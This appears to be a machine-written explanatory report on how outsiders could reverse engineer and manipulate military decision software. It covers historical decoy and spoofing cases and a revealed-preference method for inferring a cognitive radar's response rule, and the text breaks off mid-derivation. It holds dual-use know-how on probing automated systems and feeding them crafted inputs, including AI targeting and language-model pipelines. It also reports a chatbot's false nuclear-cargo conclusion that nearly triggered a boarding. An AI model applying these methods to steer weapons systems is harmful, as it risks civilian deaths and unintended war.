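# Reverse Engineering an Opponent's Military Decision Algorithms and Manipulating Its Automated Responses

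## What are military decision algorithms, and which of them act on their own?

A military decision algorithm is software that turns sensor data or reports into a warning, a recommendation or an action. Armed forces use such software on warships, in the headquarters that choose targets for air strikes, and in intelligence analysis. A small part of it can fire a weapon without waiting for a person, but most of it gives a list or a paragraph to a person who decides what to do. All of it follows a response rule, which maps what the software observes to what it does or recommends. Reverse engineering means working out that rule from outside. Manipulation means supplying inputs chosen to trigger a particular response. The result could be a wasted missile, a strike on the wrong building or, at worst, a war that neither side had planned.

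### One contact, from sensor to action

Picture a warship with one radar and a short program behind it (the numbers are invented). The radar picks up an echo 60 kilometres away, and the program joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the contact a position, a heading and a speed. Next comes classification. The program compares the track with those of airliners, fighters and missiles, checks for a reply from a transponder (a radio that answers with the aircraft's identity), gets none, and attaches the label "unknown aircraft". Then it ranks the threat. Suppose it does so by a single quantity:

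time to arrival = distance ÷ closing speed

The unknown aircraft is 60 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 200 seconds. Another contact is only 20 kilometres away but closing at 50 metres per second, so it will take 400 seconds, and the program ranks it below the unknown aircraft. The program recommends a radio warning when the time falls below 300 seconds and recommends that the captain fire when it falls below 60. The last step is the action itself, which the designers can leave to the captain or automate without changing the earlier steps.

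The pilot of the unknown aircraft controls nearly every quantity in that calculation. If he slows to 100 metres per second, his time to arrival triples and he drops to the bottom of the list. Real systems use far more inputs, some of them hard to fake, but manipulation is conceivable because the party being observed always supplies part of the evidence.

The Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the data company Palantir runs for the US Defense Department, carries out the same chain across a whole theatre of war. It combines satellite imagery, other sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. It then turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assesses the available assets and presents a commander with options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), which describes a Pentagon demonstration. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, which reports remarks by the Pentagon's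 chief digital and AI officer, says users follow the outcome in the same interface. TVN24's Polish-language *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites a BBC account in which people familiar with the system said that imagery passed from Maven to language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

A commander who reads such a page is choosing among options that software has already sorted. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that the commander keeps formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which courses of action look feasible. An outsider could therefore influence the choice by manipulating any earlier step, without targeting the commander directly.

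### Rules, trained models and language models

The warship's program is a hand-written rule with thresholds that an engineer typed in. An outsider cannot read the code but can watch how the ships behave. If ships of one class keep radioing warnings at about the same point, the threshold is not hard to guess. Such rules are short and always give the same output for the same input. But the owner can change a threshold overnight, and the outsider may not notice for months.

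A trained model learns its rule from examples. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Project Maven, which grew into the present platform, began in 2017 with convolutional neural networks (models suited to images) that learned to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data. Such a model's rule is stored in a very large set of numerical weights, and even its owner cannot read it as a list of conditions. The owner also doesn't know in advance everywhere the model will fail. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Outsiders can usually observe little, since a label on an analyst's screen leaves no public trace unless a strike follows.

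A large language model is trained on so much text that one model can summarise a report, write code or answer a question about a ship's cargo. Outsiders have an unusual advantage with these systems because models closely related to the military's are sold to the public. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal, offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, ExecutiveGov reports. A former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Opponents also use commercial models. The AI company Anthropic has disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary used its model, Claude, to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

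Someone with access to a model still knows only part of how a military system built on it behaves. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy versions tuned for military use. It can also add instructions and classified data that ordinary customers never see. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. And a platform like Maven combines image classifiers with language models, so learning its response rule means learning how several programs and the people who use them behave together.

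### Which of them fire

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, distinguish two uses of AI in the decision to go to war: automated self-defence and decision support. Under automated self-defence, a state would in effect delegate the start of an armed conflict to a machine in certain contexts, such as volatile encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or automatic responses to cyberattacks. With decision support, software predicts or recommends, and people make the final decision. The same distinction applies to decisions about a single weapon and target.

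The US Navy's Phalanx, an automated self-defence system already in service, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. A missile skimming the waves may leave only seconds to respond. In automatic mode, the gun searches for targets, tracks them, assesses whether they are threats, and fires. People decide beforehand when to switch that mode on and which kinds of object count as threats. The gun's range is a few kilometres at most, which limits what an outsider could achieve by fooling it, although one burst at the wrong aircraft during a crisis could have considerable political consequences.

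Maven is a decision support system. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* defines these as tools that work through large amounts of data and give recommendations to military decision-makers at every level of command. It also warns of unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". A human with formal control may have little time to exercise it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind a proposed target. There is pressure to shorten that window further, as with the software Tucker (2026) describes in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

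An officer who must approve the software's recommendations is an obstacle to an outsider seeking a particular response only to the extent that the officer is hard to predict. If the officer approves 98 of every 100 recommendations, knowing how the software responds is almost enough to predict what will happen. If the officer rejects 40 of every 100 for reasons the outsider can't observe, knowing the software is far less useful for prediction. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, pushes officers toward approving nearly everything.

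### What is publicly known of use in 2025 and 2026

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and had since passed 100,000. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 a day, consistent with the 300 to 500 that Newsmax quotes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives an earlier figure of 20,000 users by mid-2025 but cites no source.

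In Harper's account, neither official said how many of the 13,000 targets the software had proposed or how often people rejected its proposals. The rejection rate would show how much difference the human check makes. The strike rate cannot replace either figure, because many teams can review targets in parallel.

Accounts of Claude's role in the campaign rest mostly on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal first reported that US Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two people familiar with the preparations told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude inside it, generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.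 The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model.

The dispute over Claude is better documented than its military use. Anthropic had objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and just before the bombing began President Trump barred federal agencies from using the company's products and gave them six months to remove them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in a podcast that he had feared a refusal or an outage in the middle of an operation, and that the leadership was alarmed to find itself "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", as Fortune (2026) reports. In October the department stated that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".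 BBC sources cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* said the military had still been using Claude in operations against Iran the week before. The department's statement implies earlier use without specifying its purpose.

Other models have replaced Claude. The Pentagon has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that xAI's Grok was used in the strikes on Iran. An outsider who had spent the spring studying how Claude ranks targets would now understand a component that is no longer in use. Commercial supply thus makes a language model easier to study but also quicker to replace, though Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the long time needed to remove Claude showed such tools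 are "not just plug and play".

A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports, citing US officials, confirm American involvement and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If those reports are right, the strike shows how bad input can pass through the whole chain, though nobody suggests that an enemy planted the outdated data. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so how much the software contributed remains unknown.

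The United States is the best-documented user, but several other countries also use these systems. According to the Belfer Center, Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to find targets from satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* also names Russia and China as adopters, and says that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases.

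### Three actors and three steps

The problem involves the system's owner, its opponent, and sometimes a third party with an interest in relations between them. The manipulator must first learn the rule, at least well enough to predict the response to one input. They must then produce that input, either physically, as the pilot does when he changes speed, or by corrupting data on its way to the system. Finally, they must obtain the response, which in decision support requires a person to accept the system's recommendation. If each step had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the whole attempt would succeed one time in eight. In practice the chances are correlated, because someone who knows the rule well also knows which inputs are easy to produce.

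Writers in China's People's Liberation Army already treat an adversary's AI as a set of targets and assign tasks for attacking each part, Defense One (2025) reports, and a Chinese air force drone regiment has trained its pilots to sort decoys from real targets. This is evidence of intent and preparation, but it does not show that anyone has worked out a particular system's decision rule.

The most important response is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when it results from deliberate acts but nobody intended it. For example, a pilot might fly close to a warship to see how its radar crew reacts, and the ship might fire. Homeland Security News Wire describes a similar case in which an intelligence service corrupts an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system, but the damage spreads. Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party sets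 two states against each other. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Manipulating conventional systems could disturb it if the response looked like the start of a larger attack, even without interference with nuclear warning systems.

In the spring of 2026, a US analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it up the chain. Commanders took it as accurate, and aircraft were already in the air for an armed boarding when officials looked at the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it and halted the operation, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts. The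 story comes from CNN and four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. No adversary was involved. An adversary who wanted the same result would have needed to predict how the chatbot would interpret a doctored manifest, and to rely on officials not checking the report closely.

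## Has anyone exploited an opponent's automated responses before?

Armed forces have exploited opponents' predictable responses many times, mostly against air defences. A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and a crew that finds an intruder on the screen has to report it and get ready to fire, so anyone who can imitate an intruder can provoke a fairly predictable response. Nearly all the military examples involved trained people, so they are evidence about how people follow drill as much as about how machines respond. The closest case to pure software comes from financial markets, where a trader in London spent several years fooling other people's trading programs.

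### A ghost aircraft off Cuba

After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, President Eisenhower ruled that the U-2's successor, OXCART, would not cross Soviet territory unless the CIA could prove that Soviet radars would not detect it. The agency did not know how powerful those radars were or how small an object their crews could detect. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Poteat, 2014), a memoir by the CIA engineer who took on the problem, describes how his team found out.

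Aircraft with precision instruments flew around the edges of the communist countries and along the air corridors to Berlin, listening to radar signals to measure each radar's power and coverage. Goldberg (1968), in the CIA's journal, dates an expansion of this programme to 1962–63. The flights showed that Soviet radar coverage at low altitude was much better than analysts had estimated, and the US bomber command rewrote its war plans so that its aircraft would fly in lower.

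Analysts could not learn what the radar crews noticed on their screens by listening alone. They needed a probe, an action taken to see how an opponent's system responds. In one case, they wanted to know whether a new Soviet early-warning radar called TALL KING could measure altitude. An American RB-47 over the Sea of Japan dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back, and a nearby listening post heard the Soviets report the change. This showed that the air-defence system as a whole had measured the change, but a different radar could have supplied the figure. Poteat nonetheless treats the question as settled.

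A project called PALLADIUM made Soviet radar crews see aircraft that did not exist. Its equipment picked up a radar's signal and sent it back after a varying delay, which made a false aircraft appear to approach. The team could make the aircraft look large or small, and the smallest one the Soviets tracked showed the limit of what the radar and its operators could detect together. The hard part was learning which false aircraft the Soviets had tracked, and the team managed it only after discovering that certain Soviet communications links revealed this.

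During the Cuban missile crisis, the team used PALLADIUM on a destroyer off Key West to create a false radar image of a fighter heading for Cuba. A submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay surfaced and released metal spheres of several sizes under balloons. The Americans expected the Soviet SA-2 missile crews to switch on their radars to track the fighter and to report the spheres too, which would show how small a target the radars could detect. Poteat writes that the team learned this. Cuban fighters also took off to intercept the intruder, and when one pilot radioed that he had it in sight and was about to fire, the engineer switched off the false signal.

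There was no aircraft for the pilot to see. Perhaps he mistook something else for one after his controllers told him where to look, but his report confirmed a false radar track when a human check should have exposed it. The timing was also dangerous, because Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before and the team thought an attack on an American ship was quite possible. To measure radar sensitivity, the team had caused armed aircraft to take off during a nuclear crisis, though no fighting followed.

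The War Zone also describes false radar returns aimed at Cuba under PALLADIUM, though the story of the chase is one participant's recollection, published half a century later. The measurements disappointed the CIA because they implied that Soviet radars would detect OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon. But they gave designers a target for how small a later aircraft would have to look on radar, and the F-117 stealth fighter was the first to meet it.

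### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war, when its pilots had to fly into dense Egyptian and Syrian air defences, according to *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002). The article is based on an interview with David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force in 1982. Ivry writes in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982* that the air force spent the nine years between the wars working on a system for attacking missile batteries and focused its simulations on Lebanon. Syria had moved missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in April 1981, so Israel could watch the actual target for more than a year.

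*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a study that a US Air Force major wrote from open sources, names two mistakes by Syrian missile crews that made it easy for Israel to gather intelligence on them. The crews left their SA-6 batteries dug in, even though the weapon was mobile, and Israel knew exactly where each one stood. They also switched their radars on often and used more of them than they needed in practice engagements, which let Israel record the frequencies. Small drones carrying cameras or radio receivers did much of the collecting. According to the Williams Foundation (2018), Israel flew drones in the months before the war to trigger the radars, so some of the transmissions it recorded were responses to its own probes.

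Israel also trained its opponents to stop responding. Over 13 months it held repeated exercises near the Lebanese border. Clary writes that the Syrians and the Palestine Liberation Organisation reacted to the first five as though an invasion had begun, then made no real response to the later ones. On the ninth occasion, Israel invaded. Clary calls this planned desensitisation, but the exercises also rehearsed the Israeli forces, with sorties against dummy missile sites in the Negev desert, so it is hard to tell how far the effect on the Syrians was intended and how far it was a welcome by-product.

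The attack on the batteries began at two in the afternoon on 9 June 1982. In Clary's account, the first drones over the valley were slow types the crews had seen for a year, and they probably drew little interest. Then came decoys whose speed and radar appearance resembled attacking jets, flying with the sun behind them so that the crews had to rely on radar instead of optical sights. The Syrians fired most of their available missiles at the decoys. Once the Israelis had confirmed, using receivers aboard a Boeing 707, that the radars were on and the launchers were reloading, they started the real attack with jamming, artillery and missiles that home in on radar transmissions. Aircraft then destroyed what was left with bombs.

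Ivry writes that when the attack opened, Syrian commanders ordered all their aircraft to land, and that within five minutes none was in the air. They wanted the missile crews to be able to fire at anything flying without first identifying it, which meant that a decoy only had to be airborne to draw fire. About twenty minutes later, with the batteries in trouble, the commanders reversed the order and sent fighters up every three to five minutes along the same route. Israeli pilots waited along it and shot down 26 in forty minutes. The repetition came from officers under stress rather than from software, but it still made the fighters predictable enough to ambush.

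Published accounts differ on how many batteries were destroyed and how quickly. Clary reports that 17 of 19 were destroyed in ten minutes, while according to the magazine all 19 were destroyed within two hours. Ivry gives a more exact count in his chapter. His staff told him that 13 were destroyed, each with two separate confirmations, and that the other six had fallen silent, each with one confirmation. In all three accounts, the batteries shot down no attacking aircraft that afternoon.

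Ivry also admits that Israel deliberately publicised the success of one radar aircraft, the E-2C, as a cover story for other things its air force had done. He writes that the E-2C struggled over land and that Israel later tried hard to sell it. Clary's study, which relies on press reports published by 1988, credits the E-2C with a central part in the battle, which is a reason for caution about the decoys too. The claim that drones went in first so that the radars would switch on also appears in the magazine's account. The stronger claim, that the Syrians emptied their launchers at decoys, needs better evidence than a study based on open sources can give. Ivry says that, alongside the decoys, Israel doubled its jamming and spread twice the quantity of chaff (metal strips that clutter a radar picture) that its analysts had called for.

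Some Israeli officers worried afterwards that a limited war had exposed methods they would need in a larger one. Ivry replies that the attack deterred a larger war. CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), a memorandum prepared by several US agencies, found that the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons rather than how they had used them. Moscow sent new radars, new fighters and an automated command system for air defence. The memorandum warned that Syria would need new tactics to use them well. If crews left the new radars on as freely as the old ones, the automated system would only spread the same mistakes faster.

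### Decoys over Baghdad, 1991

Iraq's air-defence network relied more on machinery. The US Defense Department's official report on the 1991 war called the part around Baghdad "multi-layered, redundant, computer-controlled", as quoted by From Balloons to Drones, a site on air-power history. The site also says that American aircraft that had spent years locating radars in Eastern Europe flew to the Gulf and found similar defences there. The United States could apply what it had learned from one opponent to another that used much the same equipment. Iraq and the Warsaw Pact could do little to prevent this without changing their equipment or training.

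The Americans then repeated the Israeli idea on a larger scale. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015), by the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis, describes a secret Air Force operation called Scathe Mean. It sent target drones into Iraq so that Iraqi crews would turn on their radars and strike aircraft following behind could destroy the radars. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*, the Air Force acquired 44 of these drones, which normally simulated enemy aircraft in exercises, and converted them into decoys. Lewis writes that 40 of them went to Saudi Arabia. The fullest account of the flights comes from a weaker source, the enthusiasts' site dstorm.eu. It says that crews launched 37 drones, generally in threes, that Iraqi aircraft caught one group, and that the rest reached their targets and circled for up to twenty minutes while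 allied aircraft attacked the radars searching for them.

The decoys probably saved aircraft, but nobody has shown how many. Lewis says the ruse "worked perfectly", and the museum says the decoys significantly reduced the coalition's losses, but neither gives a comparison that would isolate their effect. Attack helicopters opened the campaign by striking two radars, stealth aircraft hit others, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm* attributes the collapse of the defences to jamming, decoys, missiles and bombs together. The defences may also have been weaker than the official report implied. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* argues that Iraq had built the network to meet attacks from Iran and Israel and had not seriously prepared for one from the south. It quotes a US Navy assessment that the Iraqi commanders were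 unlikely to cope with a concerted air campaign.

Within days, according to a trade-press report that Lewis quotes, Iraqi crews had begun firing missiles without turning their radars on. This made the decoys useless, since their purpose was to make radars transmit. But unguided missiles seldom hit aircraft, so the coalition was happy with this response too. The crews had seen through the trick but had no good way to counter it.

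Lewis is mainly interested in how a third country might have read the operation. To launch the drones, the Air Force used a unit that had trained crews for nuclear cruise missiles, which the United States was giving up under a treaty with Moscow. The drone looks like the missile from some angles. Lewis thinks that if the Soviets had learned this unit was moving to Saudi Arabia in secret, they would have concluded that it was bringing nuclear weapons, and no reassurance would have changed their minds. They did not find out, so this is a guess. But the case shows that an input meant for one country's radar crews can also reach another country's intelligence analysts, whose response nobody has studied.

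### Cheap drones over Ukraine

Russia's use of decoys in Ukraine differs from the earlier cases because the decoys fly alongside armed drones night after night, and the defenders know decoys are among them. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones then heading for Ukraine and as much as 75 per cent of the new ones leaving the main Russian factory. It cited a person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics expert. Some decoys carry a reflector that makes a small foam or plywood aircraft look much larger on radar.

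Russia did not have to discover a secret rule. Ukraine has to treat a drone as armed until it knows otherwise, because a mistake in the other direction can destroy an apartment block or a power station. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 armed drones approach a city whose defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. All 50 fall. Now add 50 decoys that look the same on radar. The defenders can stop 60 of the 100, and if they choose blindly they will stop about 30 of the armed ones:

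armed drones that get through = 50 × (100 − 60) ÷ 100 = 20

Even if the defenders know the plan, they can lose to it 20 times unless they learn to tell the drones apart or shoot them down more cheaply. Ukraine has worked on both. To save its expensive missiles, it has used machine-gun teams and electronic jamming, and later inexpensive interceptor drones.

The decoys' effectiveness is hard to measure because the Ukrainian air force usually counts them together with armed drones. On 7 September 2025 it reported 810 drones of both kinds in one night, a record at the time, and said it had shot down or disabled 747. That 92 per cent interception rate is a poor guide to how many warheads the defenders stopped, because the number of decoys among the 747 is unknown.

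Three nights later, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and investigators identified many of them as Gerberas, a cheap decoy. Allied fighters, including Dutch F-35s, shot down at least three, and Poland asked for formal consultations with its NATO allies. Polish and allied leaders disagreed in public about whether Russia had sent the drones on purpose, but radar crews, pilots and diplomats had to respond either way. If Russia did send them on purpose, it learned for very little money which aircraft NATO would send up and how soon.

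### Spoofing, and the crash of 6 May 2010

In a modern futures market, programs place most of the orders and react to each other in fractions of a second. Each program can read the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at every price. Many predict that the price is about to fall when there are more offers to sell than to buy. In spoofing, a trader exploits these predictions by placing orders he means to cancel, so that other participants react to them.

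A toy program might measure the balance of the book like this:

imbalance = (buy orders − sell orders) ÷ (buy orders + sell orders)

With buy orders for 100 contracts and sell orders for 100, the imbalance is zero. A trader adds offers to sell another 300, priced slightly above the market so that nobody is likely to accept them. The imbalance becomes (100 − 400) ÷ 500, or −0.6. If the program cuts its prices whenever the imbalance falls below −0.5, the trader can buy from it at the lower price and then cancel the 300. He can do this without seeing the program's code, as long as he knows that enough of the market behaves roughly this way, which he can learn by watching prices after a large order appears.

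Navinder Singh Sarao manipulated other traders' automated responses in the S&P 500 futures market from his parents' house in west London. He had a programmer write software that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that everyone could see them but almost nobody could trade with them. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in a US federal court to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up nearly $13 million in gains. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. This is the best-documented case of one person manipulating other people's automated responses, because the orders were all on record and he admitted their purpose.

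His part in the flash crash is a separate question. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, which uses the crash as a warning about military AI, puts the losses at about $1 trillion and says investigators found high-frequency trading programs to be the main cause. The investigators were staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, instead traced the fall to an already nervous market and one large investor's decision to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

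That rule created a feedback loop. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and then sold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding any real buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the selling program offers 900 in the next. If the fast programs pass contracts around until the volume reaches 40,000, it offers 3,600, even though no more people want to buy them. The regulators found that in one 14-second stretch, fast traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange stopped the fall in the futures.

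The 2010 report did not name spoofing as a cause of the crash. Five years later, the US government charged Sarao and connected him with it. The CFTC alleged that he kept his layered orders in the market for more than two hours on the day of the crash, that his software changed them over 19,000 times, and that at times they made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. Its head of enforcement said Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash, which is a weaker claim than the headlines saying he crashed the market.

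*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) disputes even the weaker claim. It reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. It also found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data, and its simulation produced a similar collapse without any spoofing. The government accused Sarao of using the same technique on many other days, when no similar crash occurred. His guilty plea proves that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. His orders may have made a fragile market slightly more fragile.

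### What carries over to military software

The Israelis recorded radar transmissions, the CIA monitored communications links, and Sarao watched prices. They all needed an output they could observe and enough time or repetition to connect it with an input, but none of them needed the opponent's code. A trader gets thousands of attempts a day at almost no risk, while an air force may get a few dozen before the opponent notices, and each one may end with a pilot about to fire. Outsiders can observe far less when the software only advises a commander.

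The people in the military cases made the systems both easier and harder to exploit. Syrian officers who sent fighters down the same route every few minutes were as predictable as any program, but the Iraqi crews changed their behaviour within days, without waiting for an engineer. A program keeps responding in the same way until somebody updates it, and its owner may not know that anyone is exploiting it. The market case is the best evidence here about programs, because it is the only one in which software responded without human involvement. However, the exploiters were after money, and the programs' owners could switch them off without risking defeat in a war.

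Successes are also overrepresented in the record, because air forces and museums celebrate the decoys that worked, while people rarely write about probes that taught them nothing. The record contains no case of someone studying an opponent's response rule and then using it to start or widen a war. The manipulators wanted to make opponents switch on radars or waste missiles, or to get a better price. The most famous false alarm in nuclear warning, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in September 1983, was not caused by manipulation.

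## How can an outsider infer a response rule by watching the responses?

The engineers behind PALLADIUM and the trader in London worked out by trial and judgement how their targets would respond. Engineers have since published a mathematical method for doing this with cognitive radars, which adapt their settings to whatever they are tracking. The method tests whether a radar's responses fit any fixed objective and, if they do, narrows down what the radar will do next. Vikram Krishnamurthy, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, and his colleagues developed much of it with funding from the research offices of the US Air Force and Army.

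### Treating a radar as a shopper

A cognitive radar estimates a target's position and motion, then chooses the shape of its next pulses or how long to point its beam at each target. Its time and power are limited, so whatever it uses on one target is unavailable for the others. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a shopper with a fixed budget. Since 1938, economists have studied how to infer a shopper's tastes from prices and purchases alone, an approach called revealed preference.

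Suppose an outsider flies several drones near the radar, and each drone carries a receiver that measures how much of the time the beam is on it. The probe, written α, is a list of prices, one for each drone. A drone's price is the precision with which the radar can already predict its movement, so a pilot lowers the price by manoeuvring more. The response, β, lists the time the radar gives to each drone. The radar has to stay within a budget:

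α·β ≤ 1

Here α·β is the sum, over all the drones, of each drone's price times the time spent on it. The 1 is only a choice of units. The utility, U(β), is a score that the radar's software makes as large as it can. The outsider doesn't know U and assumes only that it rises whenever any drone gets more time. A radar is a utility maximiser if each of its responses has the highest U that the budget allows.

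The budget is the weakest part of the comparison, because a radar doesn't spend money. The researchers derive the prices from a standard model of tracking, the Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. They assume that the outsider knows how the drones' manoeuvres and the radar's measurement errors enter that model. They also analyse a version in which the radar minimises its effort while keeping its tracking error below a limit. The budget is then a curve instead of a straight line, and a similar test still works. But an outsider has to know which of the two problems the radar is solving, because a high price has nearly opposite meanings in them.

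### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a way to settle, from a finite record of prices and purchases, whether any utility could explain them. Number the observations, and let α_t and β_t be the probe and the response in observation t. By Afriat's theorem, a utility that explains the whole record exists if and only if the observer can find numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every observation, such that

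u_s − u_t − λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) ≤ 0

for every pair of observations s and t.

Here u_t is the utility of response t, and λ_t is the rate at which a slightly larger budget would have added utility at that moment. The term α_t·(β_s − β_t) is the extra cost of response s over response t, at the prices of observation t. Under the inequality, the utility of s can exceed that of t by at most λ_t times this extra cost. If s would have cost less, the extra cost is negative and s must have lower utility than t, because the radar could have chosen s but chose t.

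An observer can also check the record without solving any inequalities. Whenever the radar picks a response over one that would have used less of its resources, the chosen response must rank above the other. The record fails if these rankings form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Both methods take little computing. Twenty probes give 400 inequalities in 40 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can solve easily.

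If the numbers exist, they also supply a utility that fits:

U(β) = the smallest value, over all t, of u_t + λ_t α_t·(β − β_t)

The radar may not be using this formula. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that the data can only narrow the possibilities to a set of utilities. A formula that ranks all responses in the same order fits equally well, so an outsider cannot learn how strongly the radar favours one response over another. Other utilities in the set match the recorded responses but differ on unrecorded ones, which matters more for prediction.

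### Two drones and two probes

In this example with invented numbers, a radar tracks two drones, and time is measured in tenths of the radar's total. The outsider probes twice, first making one drone take more time to track and then the other. The table shows how two radars respond to the same probes, and how much time each response would have taken under the other probe.

| | Probe (0.5, 0.25) | Probe (0.25, 0.5) |
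|---|---|---|
| Radar 1 | picks (1, 2), cost 1; (2, 1) would cost 1.25 | picks (2, 1), cost 1; (1, 2) would cost 1.25 |
| Radar 2 | picks (1.5, 1), cost 1; (1, 1.5) would cost 0.875 | picks (1, 1.5), cost 1; (1.5, 1) would cost 0.875 |

Radar 1's responses are consistent with maximising a utility. Each response would have been over budget on the other occasion, so the two choices cannot conflict. Setting both u's and both λ's to 1 satisfies Afriat's inequalities, and the formula then gives a utility equal to the smaller of 0.5a + 0.25b and 0.25a + 0.5b, where a and b are the times spent on the two drones.

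Radar 2 does not fit. On the first probe it picked (1.5, 1) when (1, 1.5) would have used less of its budget, and on the second it did the reverse, so each response would have to rank above the other. The inequalities require u_2 − u_1 to be at most −0.125λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 to be at most −0.125λ_2. Added together, they require zero to be at most a negative number, which is impossible.

Passing such a short test means little, because a radar that picked a point at random along each budget line would pass eight times out of nine. Radar 1's responses also fit the simple product a × b just as well as the formula above. But for a new probe of (0.2, 0.3), the product predicts a response of (2.5, 1.67), while the formula predicts (2, 2).

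Krishnamurthy therefore predicts a set of responses, containing every one that uses up the budget and leaves the whole record free of contradictions. The size of the set depends on the new probe. Suppose the outsider next tries (0.4, 0.4) on radar 1. Each earlier response would now use 1.2, which exceeds the budget, so the radar could choose neither. Its new choice would not reject an available earlier response, so it could not contradict the record, and every point on the budget line remains possible. The probe is also useless as a test, because a radar with no objective at all would pass it.

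Now suppose that the drones manoeuvre a little harder and the probe is (0.3, 0.3). The earlier responses would cost 0.9 each, so the radar can afford both and passes them over for something else. Its new pick must rank above both, which means that it cannot have been affordable on either earlier occasion. At the first probe's prices this requires

0.5a + 0.25b > 1

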